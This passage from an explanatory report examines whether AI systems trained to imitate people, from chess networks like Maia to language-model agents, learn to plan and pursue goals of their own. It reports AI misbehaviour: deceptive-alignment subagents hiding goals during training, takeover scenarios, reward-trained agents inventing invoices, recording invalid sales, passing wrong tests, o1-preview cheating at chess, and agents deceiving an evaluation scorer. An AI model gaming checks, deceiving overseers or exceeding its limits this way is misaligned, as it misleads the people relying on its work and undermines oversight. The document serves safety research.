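| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, with further training | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt and its reasoning switched off | 7 steps |
| Best models trained on 5 steps, tested on longer branches | 8 steps |

Beating random guessing is a low standard, so these figures don't show that the models solved such puzzles reliably. By contrast, models trained to write out each step solved 20-step puzzles, the longest tested, after only 20 training updates.

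The limit depends more on what the models learned than on how many steps they could carry out. Models that Xu and colleagues trained directly on puzzles of six, seven or eight steps did no better than chance, although models trained on five-step puzzles could solve some of the longer ones. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small networks trained on a mixture of short and long puzzles solved ones with at least 15 steps almost perfectly.

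Chess games and human writing also contain both short and long problems, which could help a network learn to look ahead gradually. Networks trained in the ordinary way might therefore look further ahead than the limits in the table. Those limits also can't be compared directly with the seven moves in Cruz's study, because following a branch doesn't require weighing an opponent's replies.

### Plans that models write out

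Reasoning models write at length before they answer, and in a game they often describe possible moves and replies. Chen and colleagues tested whether these written plans affect the models' choices. They had 27 language models play 1,404 games of four-in-a-row, then used GPT-5 to turn the written reasoning into tree diagrams of the moves each model had considered. This analysis included only the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, so it left out GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which provide only summaries.

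The models' plans were shallow, with average depths ranging from 1 to about 3.5 moves across models, compared with an estimated 4 to 6 for people. Models that considered more first moves won more often. Once the researchers accounted for this, looking further ahead made no clear difference to how often a model won.

Chen and colleagues then tried to predict the models' moves from the trees. One method used the whole tree and chose the first move with the best outcome if both sides played well. The other judged only the position immediately after each first move. The second method predicted every language model's moves better. It alone was right in 1,236 cases, while the first alone was right in 512.

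The researchers also edited the written reasoning of three models and had each model choose again. When they deleted everything about the chosen move, along with the final decision, the models changed their move 32 to 60 percent of the time. When they put back only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences, the figure fell to between 2.5 and 4.5 percent. Also putting back the deeper analysis lowered it by at most a further 2.1 percentage points.

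The written reasoning clearly affects the choice, mostly through its shallow part. This may be because the models often misjudge positions several moves ahead, which would make it sensible to give those positions little weight.

The editing experiment may underestimate the effect of deeper analysis. If a model worked through several moves and then wrote "this move wins" in a paragraph about the first move, deleting the analysis would leave its conclusion in place. The shallow method's better predictions are separate evidence that deeper analysis had little effect, but they depend on a simple formula for judging positions. The comparison with people is also uncertain, because the researchers read the models' plans from text but estimated people's plans from their choices.

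These results are about language models as developers release them. Some, such as DeepSeek-R1, were trained to predict text and then trained further with rewards for correct answers. A model trained only to predict text might write plans that look human but depend on them even less, because it is trained to write what a person would write next, whether or not the plan leads to a good choice.

Xu and colleagues find their results encouraging for people who want to oversee an agent by reading its reasoning, because a model that can plan only a few steps within one pass would have to write down any longer plan. Chen and colleagues warn that a written plan may not be what determined the model's choice. They can both be right, since the absence of a long plan in an agent's reasoning is some evidence that it doesn't have one, but an agent may not follow a long plan it has written down.

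## Would an accurate imitator of people pursue outcomes of its own?

An imitator of people would probably not pursue outcomes of its own while it remained accurate, but accuracy in training doesn't guarantee accuracy elsewhere. David Krueger, an AI researcher, argues that training a model to imitate people may produce a planner whose goals differ from theirs. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a planner would be a poor imitation. Chess networks show that a model can estimate who will win without choosing its moves in order to win. These networks can't show which goal a learned planner would adopt, because nearly all chess players want to win.

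### Krueger's argument

People often choose what to do by planning. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), Krueger argues that a flexible model trained to predict their decisions should approximate the process behind those decisions, including the planning. The approximation won't be exact, so the model may contain a planner with goals somewhat different from people's. Such a planner could be dangerous because it might seek money, influence and control, which help with almost any goal.

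Krueger gives the example of a person who plans only a certain distance ahead, imitated by an AI that has learned to plan without that limit. Suppose a manager counts only the first two years of a project's benefits. She approves a project that costs $10,000 and saves $1,000 a month, because it will save $24,000 in that time. A planner with no time limit would approve it too. If the project cost $50,000 instead, she would reject it and the planner would approve it, but a model can't learn her limit from records that contain no such project.

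Krueger also worries that the learned planner could be stronger than the human one. "Do whatever best achieves the goal" is a short rule, while a full description of how a person plans would have to include habits, shortcuts and lapses of attention. If training favors simple explanations, it might favor the stronger planner.

The argument applies to any demonstrator that plans, human or not. Leela's network learned some look-ahead by imitating a search program, so imitating a planner can produce at least part of the ability to plan.

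Krueger is quite unsure how much the problem matters. He notes that small mistakes in imitating a person may be harmless, and that developers could choose types of models that are unlikely to learn to plan.

### Would training remove an optimal planner?

Cohen and Hutter (*AI Magazine*, 2025) answer six arguments that imitators could cause extinction, including Krueger's. In their version of his argument, if some recorded actions fit both "achieve X in the best possible way" and "achieve X as a person would", an imitator may learn the first rule because it is simpler. The best possible way to achieve X might begin with taking control of humanity.

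Cohen and Hutter reply that no human has ever behaved optimally in this sense. People spend hours on the wording of a paper, and engineers work for years to make smaller computer chips, but none of them first takes over the world to make sure they succeed. Even very thorough human effort is therefore evidence against the hypothesis that people plan optimally.

A small amount of such evidence can outweigh a large advantage in simplicity. Suppose a learner initially considers the optimal planner a million times more probable than a human-like one. Each recorded action that the human-like planner is twice as likely to take as the optimal planner halves that ratio. After 20 such actions the two are about equally probable, and after 40 the human-like planner is about a million times more probable.

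Cohen and Hutter address the possibility that a model might imitate people in most situations and plan optimally in a few where the data fit both rules. They answer that a predictor has to account for all its training data, and that a rule with exceptions is more complicated than imitating people throughout. They also consider whether a messy learning system could settle on the wrong one of two similar explanations. Training scores each explanation on its own predictions, so if a small change would improve them, an advanced learning algorithm will probably make it.

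These replies work well against a planner that would have behaved differently from people somewhere in the data, but less well against the planner in the manager example, which made the same decisions she did. A planner that wanted more control but saw no realistic way to get it might also behave like an ordinary employee. Training can remove such a planner only if the records include opportunities it would have taken and people didn't.

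Krueger has also raised the concern that a neural network might learn to plan in general before it learns the limits on human planning, and that it would be dangerous in between. But during ordinary pre-training, the network only assigns probabilities to existing text, so it would have little opportunity to do harm unless developers stopped training during that period and used it.

### Could part of the model take over?

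Several of the other arguments are about a subagent, a part of the model that has a goal and might gain control of the whole model's output.

Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that good prediction sometimes requires deciding what to pay attention to. A subagent that makes these decisions would aim to predict accurately, and might conclude that controlling the world's resources would help. Cohen and Hutter answer that the subagent would need a reason to believe that its choices affect the world. The simplest belief that fits its experience is that its choices affect only the current calculation, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no outside effects until it produces an output. The subagent may know a great deal about Earth, including the computer it runs on, without knowing what would happen on Earth if it chose differently.

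This reply is stronger for a model that only predicts recorded text than for an agent, which receives the results of its commands. Cohen and colleagues point out that leading language models are also trained by reward. Such training can teach a model that its outputs have effects.

In 2023, Yudkowsky argued that a model able to simulate a person planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this but reply that a planning subroutine only computes a plan. It takes a goal and a list of available actions and their effects, and returns a series of actions. If the goal is to manufacture computers, the plan may involve sending emails and using a bank account, but no computers get made unless something carries out the plan. The imitator uses the subroutine to predict what a person would do, and making that prediction does not directly carry out the subroutine's plans.

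In a language-model agent, a surrounding program carries out the actions the model chooses. If the model imitates a person planning a fraud, the program may carry out the fraud. The reply shows that an agent's plans would serve the goals of the person the model is imitating, and that a goal of the model's own would need a separate explanation. Those plans could still be harmful.

The most elaborate argument comes from Hubinger and his colleagues' work on deceptive alignment. In this scenario, a subagent imitates people during training so that training won't change it, then pursues its own goal once people use the model. Cohen and Hutter point out that the original examples involved agents trained by reward. They also question the beliefs that the subagent would need. Nothing in imitation training requires it to believe that the world continues after the next parameter update, or that the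 model people later use will still be "it".

They also argue that training would gradually remove the subagent. During training, the subagent only approves the prediction made by another part of the network. A fixed "yes" would work equally well, so the subagent's parameters would be more useful for something else, such as recognizing exceptions. Similarly, a network that learned to identify both the subjects of pictures and the artists in audio recordings would gradually lose the second ability if it were then trained only on pictures.

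Cohen and Hutter say that this argument is not conclusive, partly because it depends on the network's design. If the subagent shares parameters with the part that imitates people, changes to one also affect the other. The argument also requires that reusing those parameters would still improve the model's predictions. Once a model predicts about as well as it can, there may be little pressure to remove a part that doesn't harm its predictions.

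Fiction is another possible source of dangerous goals. An imitator continuing a story about a superintelligent AI might write the actions of a character who takes over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that the human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so an accurate imitation of the author wouldn't contain a working plan. This is a good reply about extinction, but it doesn't cover smaller harms, because many authors know enough to describe a working burglary or password theft.

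### What would people do with unprecedented power?

Cohen and Hutter's main argument relies partly on the fact that no human has ever gained total control over humanity. One objection is that nobody has been able to, so people who would seize such control if they could and people who would refuse it may leave very similar records. Those records are therefore much better evidence of what people do with the power they have than of what they would do with far more.

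One reply is that people don't seek power without limit. A person who suddenly had $10 million could live comfortably and would have little reason to risk everything for $10 trillion. People also tend to gain power gradually, so a good imitator that was gaining power very quickly might recognize that it wasn't behaving like the people it was imitating.

Some people want more power however much they have. If they make up one percent of the people a model imitates, the model should behave like them about one percent of the time in the relevant situations when sampled at a temperature of 1. A low temperature would suppress this behavior, as it suppresses other rare behavior, provided that most people would choose differently.

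Another reply is that the rest of Cohen and Hutter's argument, that very few people would accept extinction, doesn't depend on anyone having held such power. Human extinction would kill a person's own family and friends, which hardly anyone wants. This is persuasive, but it is still a prediction about a situation nobody has faced. It also doesn't rule out an imitator that takes control and keeps everyone alive. Cohen and Hutter claim only that imitators would probably not cause extinction, so a dictatorship wouldn't contradict their paper, but the possibility is a gap in the optimistic case.

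Some people think imitators are safe mainly because they won't be powerful enough to take over, rather than because they have human motives. This reason becomes weaker if imitators can outperform the people they imitate or if thousands of copies work together.

### Would accuracy hold in new situations?

We can be most confident that an advanced imitator will imitate well when its situation is similar to its training data. An agent with access to a company's entire computer system may be in a situation that none of its demonstrators faced. A harmful plan could also consist of ordinary-looking steps, such as opening an account or requesting a password, so it might be hard to recognize as a poor imitation until late in the plan.

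Cohen and colleagues give the most rigorous reply. Their imitator asks its demonstrator for help when its models disagree, and they proved the first finite bounds on error for an agent acting in general environments. Earlier results covered only the limit of unlimited time. The bounds don't assume that new situations resemble old ones, but they don't apply to ordinary language models, which have no demonstrator to ask.

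A less formal reply is that most errors wouldn't help a model take control of anything large. That would require many correct actions in a row, which a merely confused model would be unlikely to produce. When given strange positions, Allie assigned more probability to illegal moves and didn't start playing brilliantly for a hidden purpose.

The exception is a model that stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains that two goals can produce the same behavior throughout training but different behavior outside it. Good performance in training therefore doesn't reveal which goal the model has learned. The paper also discusses Richens and Everitt's theorem that an agent capable across many conditions must have learned how causes and effects work in its environment.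 The theorem takes the agent's goal as given, so it can't be used to determine what that goal is.

Much of Krueger's disagreement with Cohen and Hutter therefore depends on whether an imitator's planning ability carries over to unfamiliar situations better than its human restraint. If it does, the result could be a capable agent with goals that no demonstrator had. If both fail together, the result is a confused agent.

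### Estimating who will win without playing to win

The chess network Maia-3 is a clear example of a model that estimates the outcome of a game but doesn't use the estimate to choose its moves. Monroe and colleagues gave it one output for the probability of each move and another for the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Litman notes that the network produces both in a single pass and plays directly from the move probabilities. If the human-like move lowers the estimated chance of winning, nothing in the program replaces it with a better one.

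Maia-3's two outputs use the same internal layers, so learning to predict results may still influence what it represents when it predicts moves. *ChessMimic* (Johnson, 2026) separates the two tasks more completely by training one set of networks to predict people's moves and another to predict who will win. The networks that predict the winner started with parameters copied from a move network, but training them never changed the move networks. The move networks predicted human moves better than Maia-2 in every rating band.

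A network may not need a separate win estimate to predict people well. *Nova*, a chess network without one, matched 54.6 percent of human moves in its developer's test on 600,000 positions, compared with 54.8 percent for Maia-3. The developer used the version of Maia-3 on the project's website, which may not be the full model. Nova could still have learned to estimate the winner internally, since this helps predict how people play when ahead or behind.

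A simple program is enough to turn a network's estimates into a way of choosing moves. Monroe and colleagues tested a single Leela chess network in two ways. When it played the move it gave the highest probability, its rating was 2374. When a program had it evaluate the position after every legal move and chose the move with the best estimate, its rating was 2466. By the Elo formula, the second version should score about 63 percent against the first, although each rating has a margin of error of about 37 points. The network's parameters were the same, so the difference came from how the program used its outputs.

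*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues that a system can forecast consequences, including those of its own outputs, without trying to bring them about. The design it proposes requires that training never favor a predictor because of what its outputs cause. This rules out reward training and subtler feedback, such as keeping whichever version of a model proves most accurate after its predictions have influenced events. Maia's training games meet this requirement to the extent that people played them without Maia's involvement, but choosing between versions of a chatbot by how many users return would violate it.

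These examples refute the claim that a model must pursue every outcome it represents, but they leave open whether Maia-3's move probabilities involve some pursuit of winning. The people it imitates are trying to win, so an accurate imitation of them will often choose moves that lead to winning, whatever happens inside the network. The kind of pursuit that matters for safety would show up in moves that help to win but that those people would not have played.

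### Why chess can't reveal the learned goal

Almost everyone in the Lichess data wants to win. A few players may settle for a quick draw or lose on purpose to lower their rating, but they are too rare to affect most predictions. If a chess imitator has learned to plan, it might work out what the particular player wants and plan for that, or it might plan for a win regardless of the player. Both methods predict nearly the same moves, so even perfect accuracy on Lichess games wouldn't show which one the network uses.

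The people who wrote a language model's training text wanted different things. A model that planned for one fixed goal would predict most of them badly, so training should favor working out each writer's goal from the text. This makes an imitator of human text less likely to adopt a single goal of its own. Imitating chess players can't test this, because nearly all of them have the same goal of winning.

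But most writers share many goals, such as money, safety and the approval of others, and their writing shows them pursuing these within ordinary human limits. A model might learn the shared goals without learning all of the limits, as in Krueger's manager example. Variety in the data helps only where the writers' goals lead them to act differently.

### A chess experiment with different goals

Researchers could begin by testing Maia-3 without modifying it. In each test position, they would find the legal move that gives the player the highest chance of winning by Maia-3's estimate. They would then compare the probability Maia-3 gives these moves with how often people play them. If the average probability is 10 percent over 10,000 positions, people should have played these moves about 1,000 times. If they played them only 800 times, Maia-3 favors winning more than the players do, since chance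 alone would rarely cause a difference of even 100.

Such a difference could arise without outcome pursuit, for example if the network overestimates weak players. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would need demonstrators with different goals. They could pay some players to win, some to draw and some to lose, and train a network on the moves without rewarding results. The network would receive each player's earlier games so it could infer the goal. The researchers would exclude one kind of position, such as endgames with rooks, from the training data for players paid to draw, but keep records of those players' moves.

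The game could also include a forbidden button that wins immediately. Players would know that pressing it was against the rules but that nobody would stop them. Ordinary chess lacks this chance to get the desired result in an unacceptable way. The training data would include the button only in fairly even positions.

| Test | An accurate imitator | A planner that always wants to win |
|---|---|---|
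| Imitating a player who wants a draw, in a rook endgame | Plays for a draw about as often as those players did | Plays for a win |
| Imitating a player who wants to win but is losing badly, with the button available | Presses it about as often as such players do | Presses it much more often |
| A winning move that few players at this rating find | Plays it about as often as they do | Plays it more often |

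The researchers should sample moves at a temperature of 1, because a lower temperature would make rare choices too infrequent. For comparison, they could have a program choose the move with the highest chance of winning, as estimated by the network. If the tests couldn't detect outcome pursuit in that program, a negative result for the imitator would be weak evidence that it doesn't pursue outcomes.

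### A language experiment with mixed goals

A similar experiment could use a simulated travel office. Participants would book trips by typing short commands, and the researchers would pay them for finding the lowest price, the shortest journey or the least polluting route. Participants would sometimes see a colleague's unused voucher, which they could use without permission to improve their result. The vouchers would be worth different amounts to the participant. The payments would have to be real, because people give up nothing when they refuse an imaginary benefit.

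The researchers would train a base model to predict the participants' commands, with no reward for good bookings, and then let it complete bookings by itself. They would also test the base model before this training, in case it had already learned from web text to take such vouchers. To see how a model that pursues outcomes behaves in the same office, they would train a copy with rewards for good bookings.

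How voucher use changes with the voucher's value would be more informative than the total. Suppose participants take a $10 voucher 2 percent of the time and a $100 voucher 4 percent of the time. A model that takes them 8 and 10 percent of the time is inaccurate, but it responds to the larger benefit about as much as participants do. A model that takes them 2 and 15 percent of the time responds much more strongly, which would be evidence of outcome pursuit. With 5,000 bookings for each value, even a difference of one or two percentage points from the human rate would usually be detectable.

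Looking inside the model for a representation of the price wouldn't settle whether it pursues outcomes of its own, because an accurate imitator also needs such a representation to predict participants who care about the price.

The researchers could test whether restraint carries over to new situations by training the model only on vouchers worth up to $100 and then offering it vouchers worth $1,000. They would need to offer the $1,000 vouchers to a separate group of participants too, because some people who ignore $100 would take $1,000. If the model took the vouchers far more often than these participants did while still making competent bookings, its planning ability would have carried over better than its restraint, as Krueger fears. If it took them as often as the participants did, that would support Cohen and Hutter's view for temptations of this size.

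## What changes when search or reward training is added to an imitator?

Developers train language-model agents with rewards after pre-training, but Maia only learned to imitate, so every inference from Maia to an agent is limited. In chess, the closest equivalent to reward training is external search, which favors moves that lead to a win. When researchers added search to imitators of human players, with a penalty for straying from human play, the networks became much stronger and predicted human moves slightly better. A similar penalty may fail to restrain a reward-trained agent, because the model it must stay close to can't rule out everything people would never do.

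### Rewards and the penalty for straying

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives one objective for rewards based on human preferences and rewards based on automatic checks. Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

average reward − λ · KL(π‖π₀)

where π₀ is the model's policy before reward training. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved. It is the logarithm of π/π₀, averaged over the responses that the new policy gives. An agent that always does something the original model did 1 percent of the time has a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6. The weight λ determines how much reward each unit of divergence costs. Developers' actual methods only approximate this objective.

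*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy with the best trade-off. For a response y with reward R(y), it is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/λ)

Reward training multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward, then rescales the results to sum to one.

Suppose an office agent can't find an invoice. The original model asks a colleague 99 percent of the time and invents an invoice 1 percent of the time. An automatic check gives a reward of 1 for any invoice in the right format and 0 for an unfinished task. The trained agent invents the invoice 2.7 percent of the time with λ at 1, 60 percent with λ at 0.2, and 99.6 percent with λ at 0.1.

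The formula also implies that some of the imitator's habits survive. Two responses that earn the same reward keep their relative probabilities, and a response that started with zero probability stays at zero.

### Adding search to Maia

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, added Monte Carlo tree search to Maia. At each step, the search explores the move with the highest value of

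Q + c · p · √N / (n + 1)

Q is the move's estimated result, p is the probability that Maia gives the move, n is the number of times the search has explored it, and N is the total number of explorations for all moves. The constant c sets how much human habits influence the search. Suppose that after 49 explorations, a popular move has p = 0.6, n = 30 and Q = 0.50, while a rare one has p = 0.02, n = 1 and Q = 0.60. With c at 1, the search explores the rare move next (0.67 against 0.64), but with c at 5 it explores the popular one (1.18 against 0.95).

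Earlier research had shown that this procedure approximately maximizes the expected result minus a penalty for diverging from the human policy. For a fixed amount of search, c therefore has much the same effect as λ in reward training. However, the search penalty uses the divergence in the opposite direction, averaged over the moves that people would play.

The table shows the percentage of human moves matched with 50 simulated continuations per move. Each Maia network predicted players in its own rating band, and a separate network predicted professional Go players.

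| Players | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1100s | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Chess, 1500s | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, 1900s | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

Search helps most with the strongest players, and the best setting for them gives less weight to the human policy. Jacob and colleagues think this is because stronger players plan more deeply and respond to smaller differences between moves. For players rated in the 1100s, the best gain is only 0.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.1.

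These results qualify McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's finding that search made Maia worse at predicting people. Search makes predictions worse at every rating in the table when it gives the human policy too little weight, but a suitable weight avoids this.

The gain in strength was much larger than the gain in accuracy. Jacob and colleagues played 1,000 games at each setting between the network with search and the same network without it, sampling both at a temperature of 1. At some settings, the version with search won over 90 percent of the games and also predicted people's moves more accurately than the version without it. A 90 percent score corresponds to a difference of about 380 rating points. Some of the gain in strength may come from filtering out random blunders, which sampling at a low temperature would also do.

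It is less certain whether Maia needs the extra strength. Jacob and colleagues conclude from Maia's Lichess ratings that the weakest networks outperform the players they imitate, while the strongest falls hundreds of points short of players rated in the 1900s. But the strongest network's performance rating of 2138 in later blitz games against much stronger opponents suggests that it doesn't fall short. Jacob and colleagues didn't test their improved version against people.

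Results were similar outside chess. In Diplomacy, a strategy game in which several players move at the same time, existing search methods predicted expert players' moves poorly. A new method that penalized departures from a policy trained on human games predicted those moves as well as imitation alone did, and it played considerably better. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, a search with a similar penalty played much better than imitation alone and predicted people's moves about as well or better.

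### Searching longer where people think longer

Allie can search using an estimate of who will win, which it learned from the results of human games. Its adaptive version varies the number of simulated continuations in proportion to the time it predicts a person would spend on the move. Zhang and colleagues, who built Allie, compared this with a fixed 50 continuations per move, which uses the same amount of computation on average. They also tested a version set to play at a rating of 2500 that always chose its top move.

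The table gives performance ratings against two groups of opponents on Lichess. The average gap is the difference between Allie's performance rating and its opponents' ratings, averaged across groups from beginners to experts.

| Version of Allie | Average gap | Against players rated about 1100 | Against players rated about 2500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled moves, no search | 127 | 1134 | 2136 |
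| Told to play at 2500, top move only | 328 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Fixed search | 80 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Adaptive search | 49 | 1196 | 2528 |

Adaptive search made Allie almost 400 points stronger against the best players but only about 60 points stronger against the weakest. Giving it a high rating as input and removing the randomness from its move choices instead made it far too strong for beginners but still much weaker than experts. So a network that imitates strong players can lack some of their calculation, and neither a higher input rating nor less randomness fully makes up for it.

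Both kinds of search barely changed Allie's move-matching accuracy. The stronger version of Allie also stayed within the human range. It played about as well as its opponents, with a performance rating of 2528 against players rated about 2500.

### Search as evidence about people

Matilda is a system that adjusts Maia-3's predictions, using Stockfish's evaluations as evidence about which move the player will choose. Its aim is still imitation, rather than using search to find a better move.

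To isolate the effect of search, Carlson trained two versions on the same data and gave only one of them the evaluations. The evaluations lowered cross-entropy by 2.3 percent for players rated 2800 to 2900, 5.1 percent for those rated 2900 to 3000, and 9.6 percent for those above 3000. Evaluations from Leela had similar effects. The version without evaluations was only about half a percent better than Maia-3, so additional games by strong players explain little of the gain. The evaluations helped most where Maia-3's highest-probability move had a tactical flaw and the player avoided that move.

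Carlson concludes that search helps only with players who calculate beyond what the imitator has learned. His chess data can't show at what rating that begins, because he had Stockfish evaluate few positions from players rated below 2800. Jacob and colleagues found a benefit for players rated in the 1900s. Carlson's Go experiment is better evidence. Search made almost no difference for strong amateurs but lowered cross-entropy by about 2 percent for professionals, in games from both 2014–15 and 2025. The earlier games predate superhuman Go programs, so those professionals weren't repeating moves they had learned from an engine.

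Matilda's main results concern prediction, so they can't show that it plays better. Together with the other two studies, they suggest that strength and human-likeness increase together when the demonstrators calculate more than the imitator does and the search keeps enough weight on the demonstrators' habits. Once those habits get too little weight, pushing further toward winning makes play less human, as the right-hand columns of the first table show.

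In chess, the goals of imitation and search are also close, because the winning moves that search is meant to find are the ones human players were trying to find. The reward for an office agent is usually a rougher measure of what people want.

### Why the penalty can fail

Cohen and colleagues examined what happens when an agent has an imperfect reward and a penalty keeps it close to a model of trusted people, rather than to the people themselves. Cohen and Hutter, two of the four authors, also argue that pure imitation is probably safe.

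They first observe that staying close to a good imitation of a person doesn't guarantee staying close to the person. Suppose an employee would never delete the company's backups. The training data for a model of her can't rule deletion out, so the model gives it a probability of one in a thousand. The model is still an excellent imitation by the measure used in training, with a divergence of only about 0.001. An agent that deletes the backups one time in a thousand matches the model exactly and incurs no penalty. But its divergence from the employee is infinite, because it sometimes does what she never would.

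Their main theorem is about an idealized imitator that considers every explanation of the demonstrators' behavior that a computer program could express, and initially gives shorter programs more weight. If something happens that has never happened before, some policy earns nearly the highest possible reward from then on, while its total divergence from the imitator stays below a fixed limit. The limit depends mainly on how long a program must be to describe the reward and recognize the new event. It doesn't depend on how safely the demonstrators behaved or how long the agent keeps acting.

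The proof compares pairs of explanations:

1. For every explanation of the demonstrators, there is another that makes the same predictions until the new event and pursues reward afterward.
2. The second explanation needs a somewhat longer program. If it is 20 bits longer, it starts with about a millionth of the first one's weight, since each bit halves the weight.
3. The event has never occurred, so both explanations have made identical predictions about all the data. No amount of that data can change their relative weight.
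4. After the event, the imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking policy at least about a millionth of its total weight. An agent can adopt that policy for a one-time divergence of about log 1,000,000, or 14.

An imitator with no reward training would act on the reward-seeking explanation only about once in a million such cases, so the theorem doesn't contradict Cohen and Hutter's argument for pure imitation. Reward training changes this because it searches for whatever scores well, including possibilities to which the imitator assigns a very low probability.

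More data helps surprisingly little. Simple events that have never happened become rarer as the record grows, but the theorem's limit rises more slowly than any computable function that grows without bound. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### The teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues also ran a small experiment with Mixtral, an open language model that had learned only to predict text. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and an unmodified copy of Mixtral wrote the student's. A separate program scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. The conversation ended after 256 word pieces.

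The researchers gave the agent, which played the teacher, a fixed budget for its total divergence from Mixtral instead of a penalty. With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned 0.5 because it counted as neutral. Empty turns are short, so many fit in one conversation, and the agent switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. With a budget of 10, it was silent less consistently.

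The agent used much of its divergence budget in the first few turns. After several silent turns, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no further divergence. In longer conversations, the agent with the larger budget was silent a larger share of the time, although its average divergence per token was lower.

A divergence of 10 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from human behavior than its divergence from Mixtral suggested. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the original model over the agent about 85 percent of the time with the smaller budget and 89 percent with the larger one.

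The experiment supports the claim that reward training can amplify simple behavior that an imitator merely fails to rule out. The behavior amplified here, a teacher staying silent, is not very dangerous, and the experiment did not test whether drastic reward-seeking is simple in the same way. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that both Mixtral and the reward training were too weak to test the theorem directly.

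One proposal is to replace the ordinary imitator with a cautious one that asks for help when its models of the demonstrator disagree. The cautious imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it. If any one model is correct, an action the demonstrator would never take therefore has a probability of zero, and reward training with a finite budget can't raise it. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version at the scale of a modern language model. This approach would also limit how far the agent could surpass people.

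### Why the same weakness is harmless in chess

| | Search with a human-trained policy in chess | Reward-trained language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the highest score requires | Excellent chess | Sometimes the exploitation of a flaw in the reward |
| Unlikely actions that could become common | Legal moves that few people play | Any text or command the agent can produce |
| Effect of odd actions on later predictions | Probably small for Maia, which has a fixed rating level | Possibly large, since the model infers the author from the text so far |

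The theorem's reasoning could also apply to a chess imitator. A fairly short program can describe "play the best move", and most games soon reach a position that has never occurred before. But at worst, a model meant to imitate an amateur would suddenly play like an engine, which would make it a poor sparring partner but harm nobody.

The property in the last row of the table determines whether the penalty for departing from human behavior shrinks as the departure continues. If search makes the 1100-level Maia network play one brilliant move, the network still predicts that the next move will be typical of players rated in the 1100s, so another brilliant move incurs about the same penalty as the first. The silent teacher, by contrast, incurred most of its penalty at the start. Success in chess is therefore weak evidence that a penalty will keep a model close to human behavior over a long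 agent task, even if the penalty has the same nominal weight.

### The same game with more actions

In 2025, Palisade Research had several language models play chess against Stockfish. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports that some of the models cheated, and that OpenAI's o1-preview was among those that sought help from Stockfish itself.

The strongest model in *LLM CHESS* (2025), OpenAI's o3 at a low reasoning setting, had an estimated rating of about 758 against a chess engine with adjustable strength. Models of that generation probably had almost no chance of beating Stockfish at full strength without breaking the rules, so breaking them may have been the only way to get the win the researchers had asked for.

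Maia can only return a move, so its clean record doesn't show what it would do if it could run another program. People also use engines to cheat at chess, so a model's cheating doesn't by itself show that it cheats more often than people would in its place. Maia and o1-preview also differ in their training, instructions and available actions. To isolate the effect of reward training, researchers have to vary the training while keeping the tasks the same.

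### Before and after reward training

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, made that comparison. Specification gaming means scoring well through an action that the developer or user didn't intend. They built eight settings that make this possible, including these:

- **Data entry.** One task file is empty. The model can report the problem or make up an answer that passes a loose check.
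- **Sales.** On the last day of the quarter, the valid sales aren't enough to meet the quota. The model can record invalid ones.
- **Programming.** One of the tests expects a wrong result. The model can give up or write code that passes it anyway.

The researchers tested four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first further with rewards for reasoning. The second model gamed the task more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. If the first model did so in 20 percent of cases, the second would do so in 26 to 54 percent. On average, the rate rose by 301 percent in the programming and data-entry settings and by 43 percent in the others. The developers had trained these models largely on mathematics and programming, so the largest increase occurred in tasks like those that had earned rewards.

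Part of the increase may reflect greater ability rather than a stronger tendency to game the settings, because some of the earlier models had trouble making progress in the more complicated settings and couldn't have gamed them. The earlier models had probably also received other kinds of post-training, so the experiment compares less reward training with more, rather than pure imitation with reward training.

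It also has no human comparison. Salespeople sometimes record doubtful sales to meet a quota, and without knowing how often they would do so here, nobody can tell whether a model behaves outside the human range. The four pairs do show the direction of the change.

All the leading models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested gamed at least some of the settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest, so reward training doesn't produce the same rate of gaming in every developer's models. Allowing a model to give up, or telling it not to exploit a particular flaw, substantially reduced gaming but didn't eliminate it.

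Such behavior also occurs outside artificial tests. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes a report by METR and Redwood Research on OpenAI agents that worked together for days to deceive an evaluation's scoring program during the Hugging Face hacking incident.

### Do human habits survive?

Byrnes points out in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that impressive achievements don't happen by chance. If an AI system could run a company successfully for years, something would have to explain how it finds the right actions. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. Either the system copies what skilled people would do, or it searches for actions that achieve its goals.

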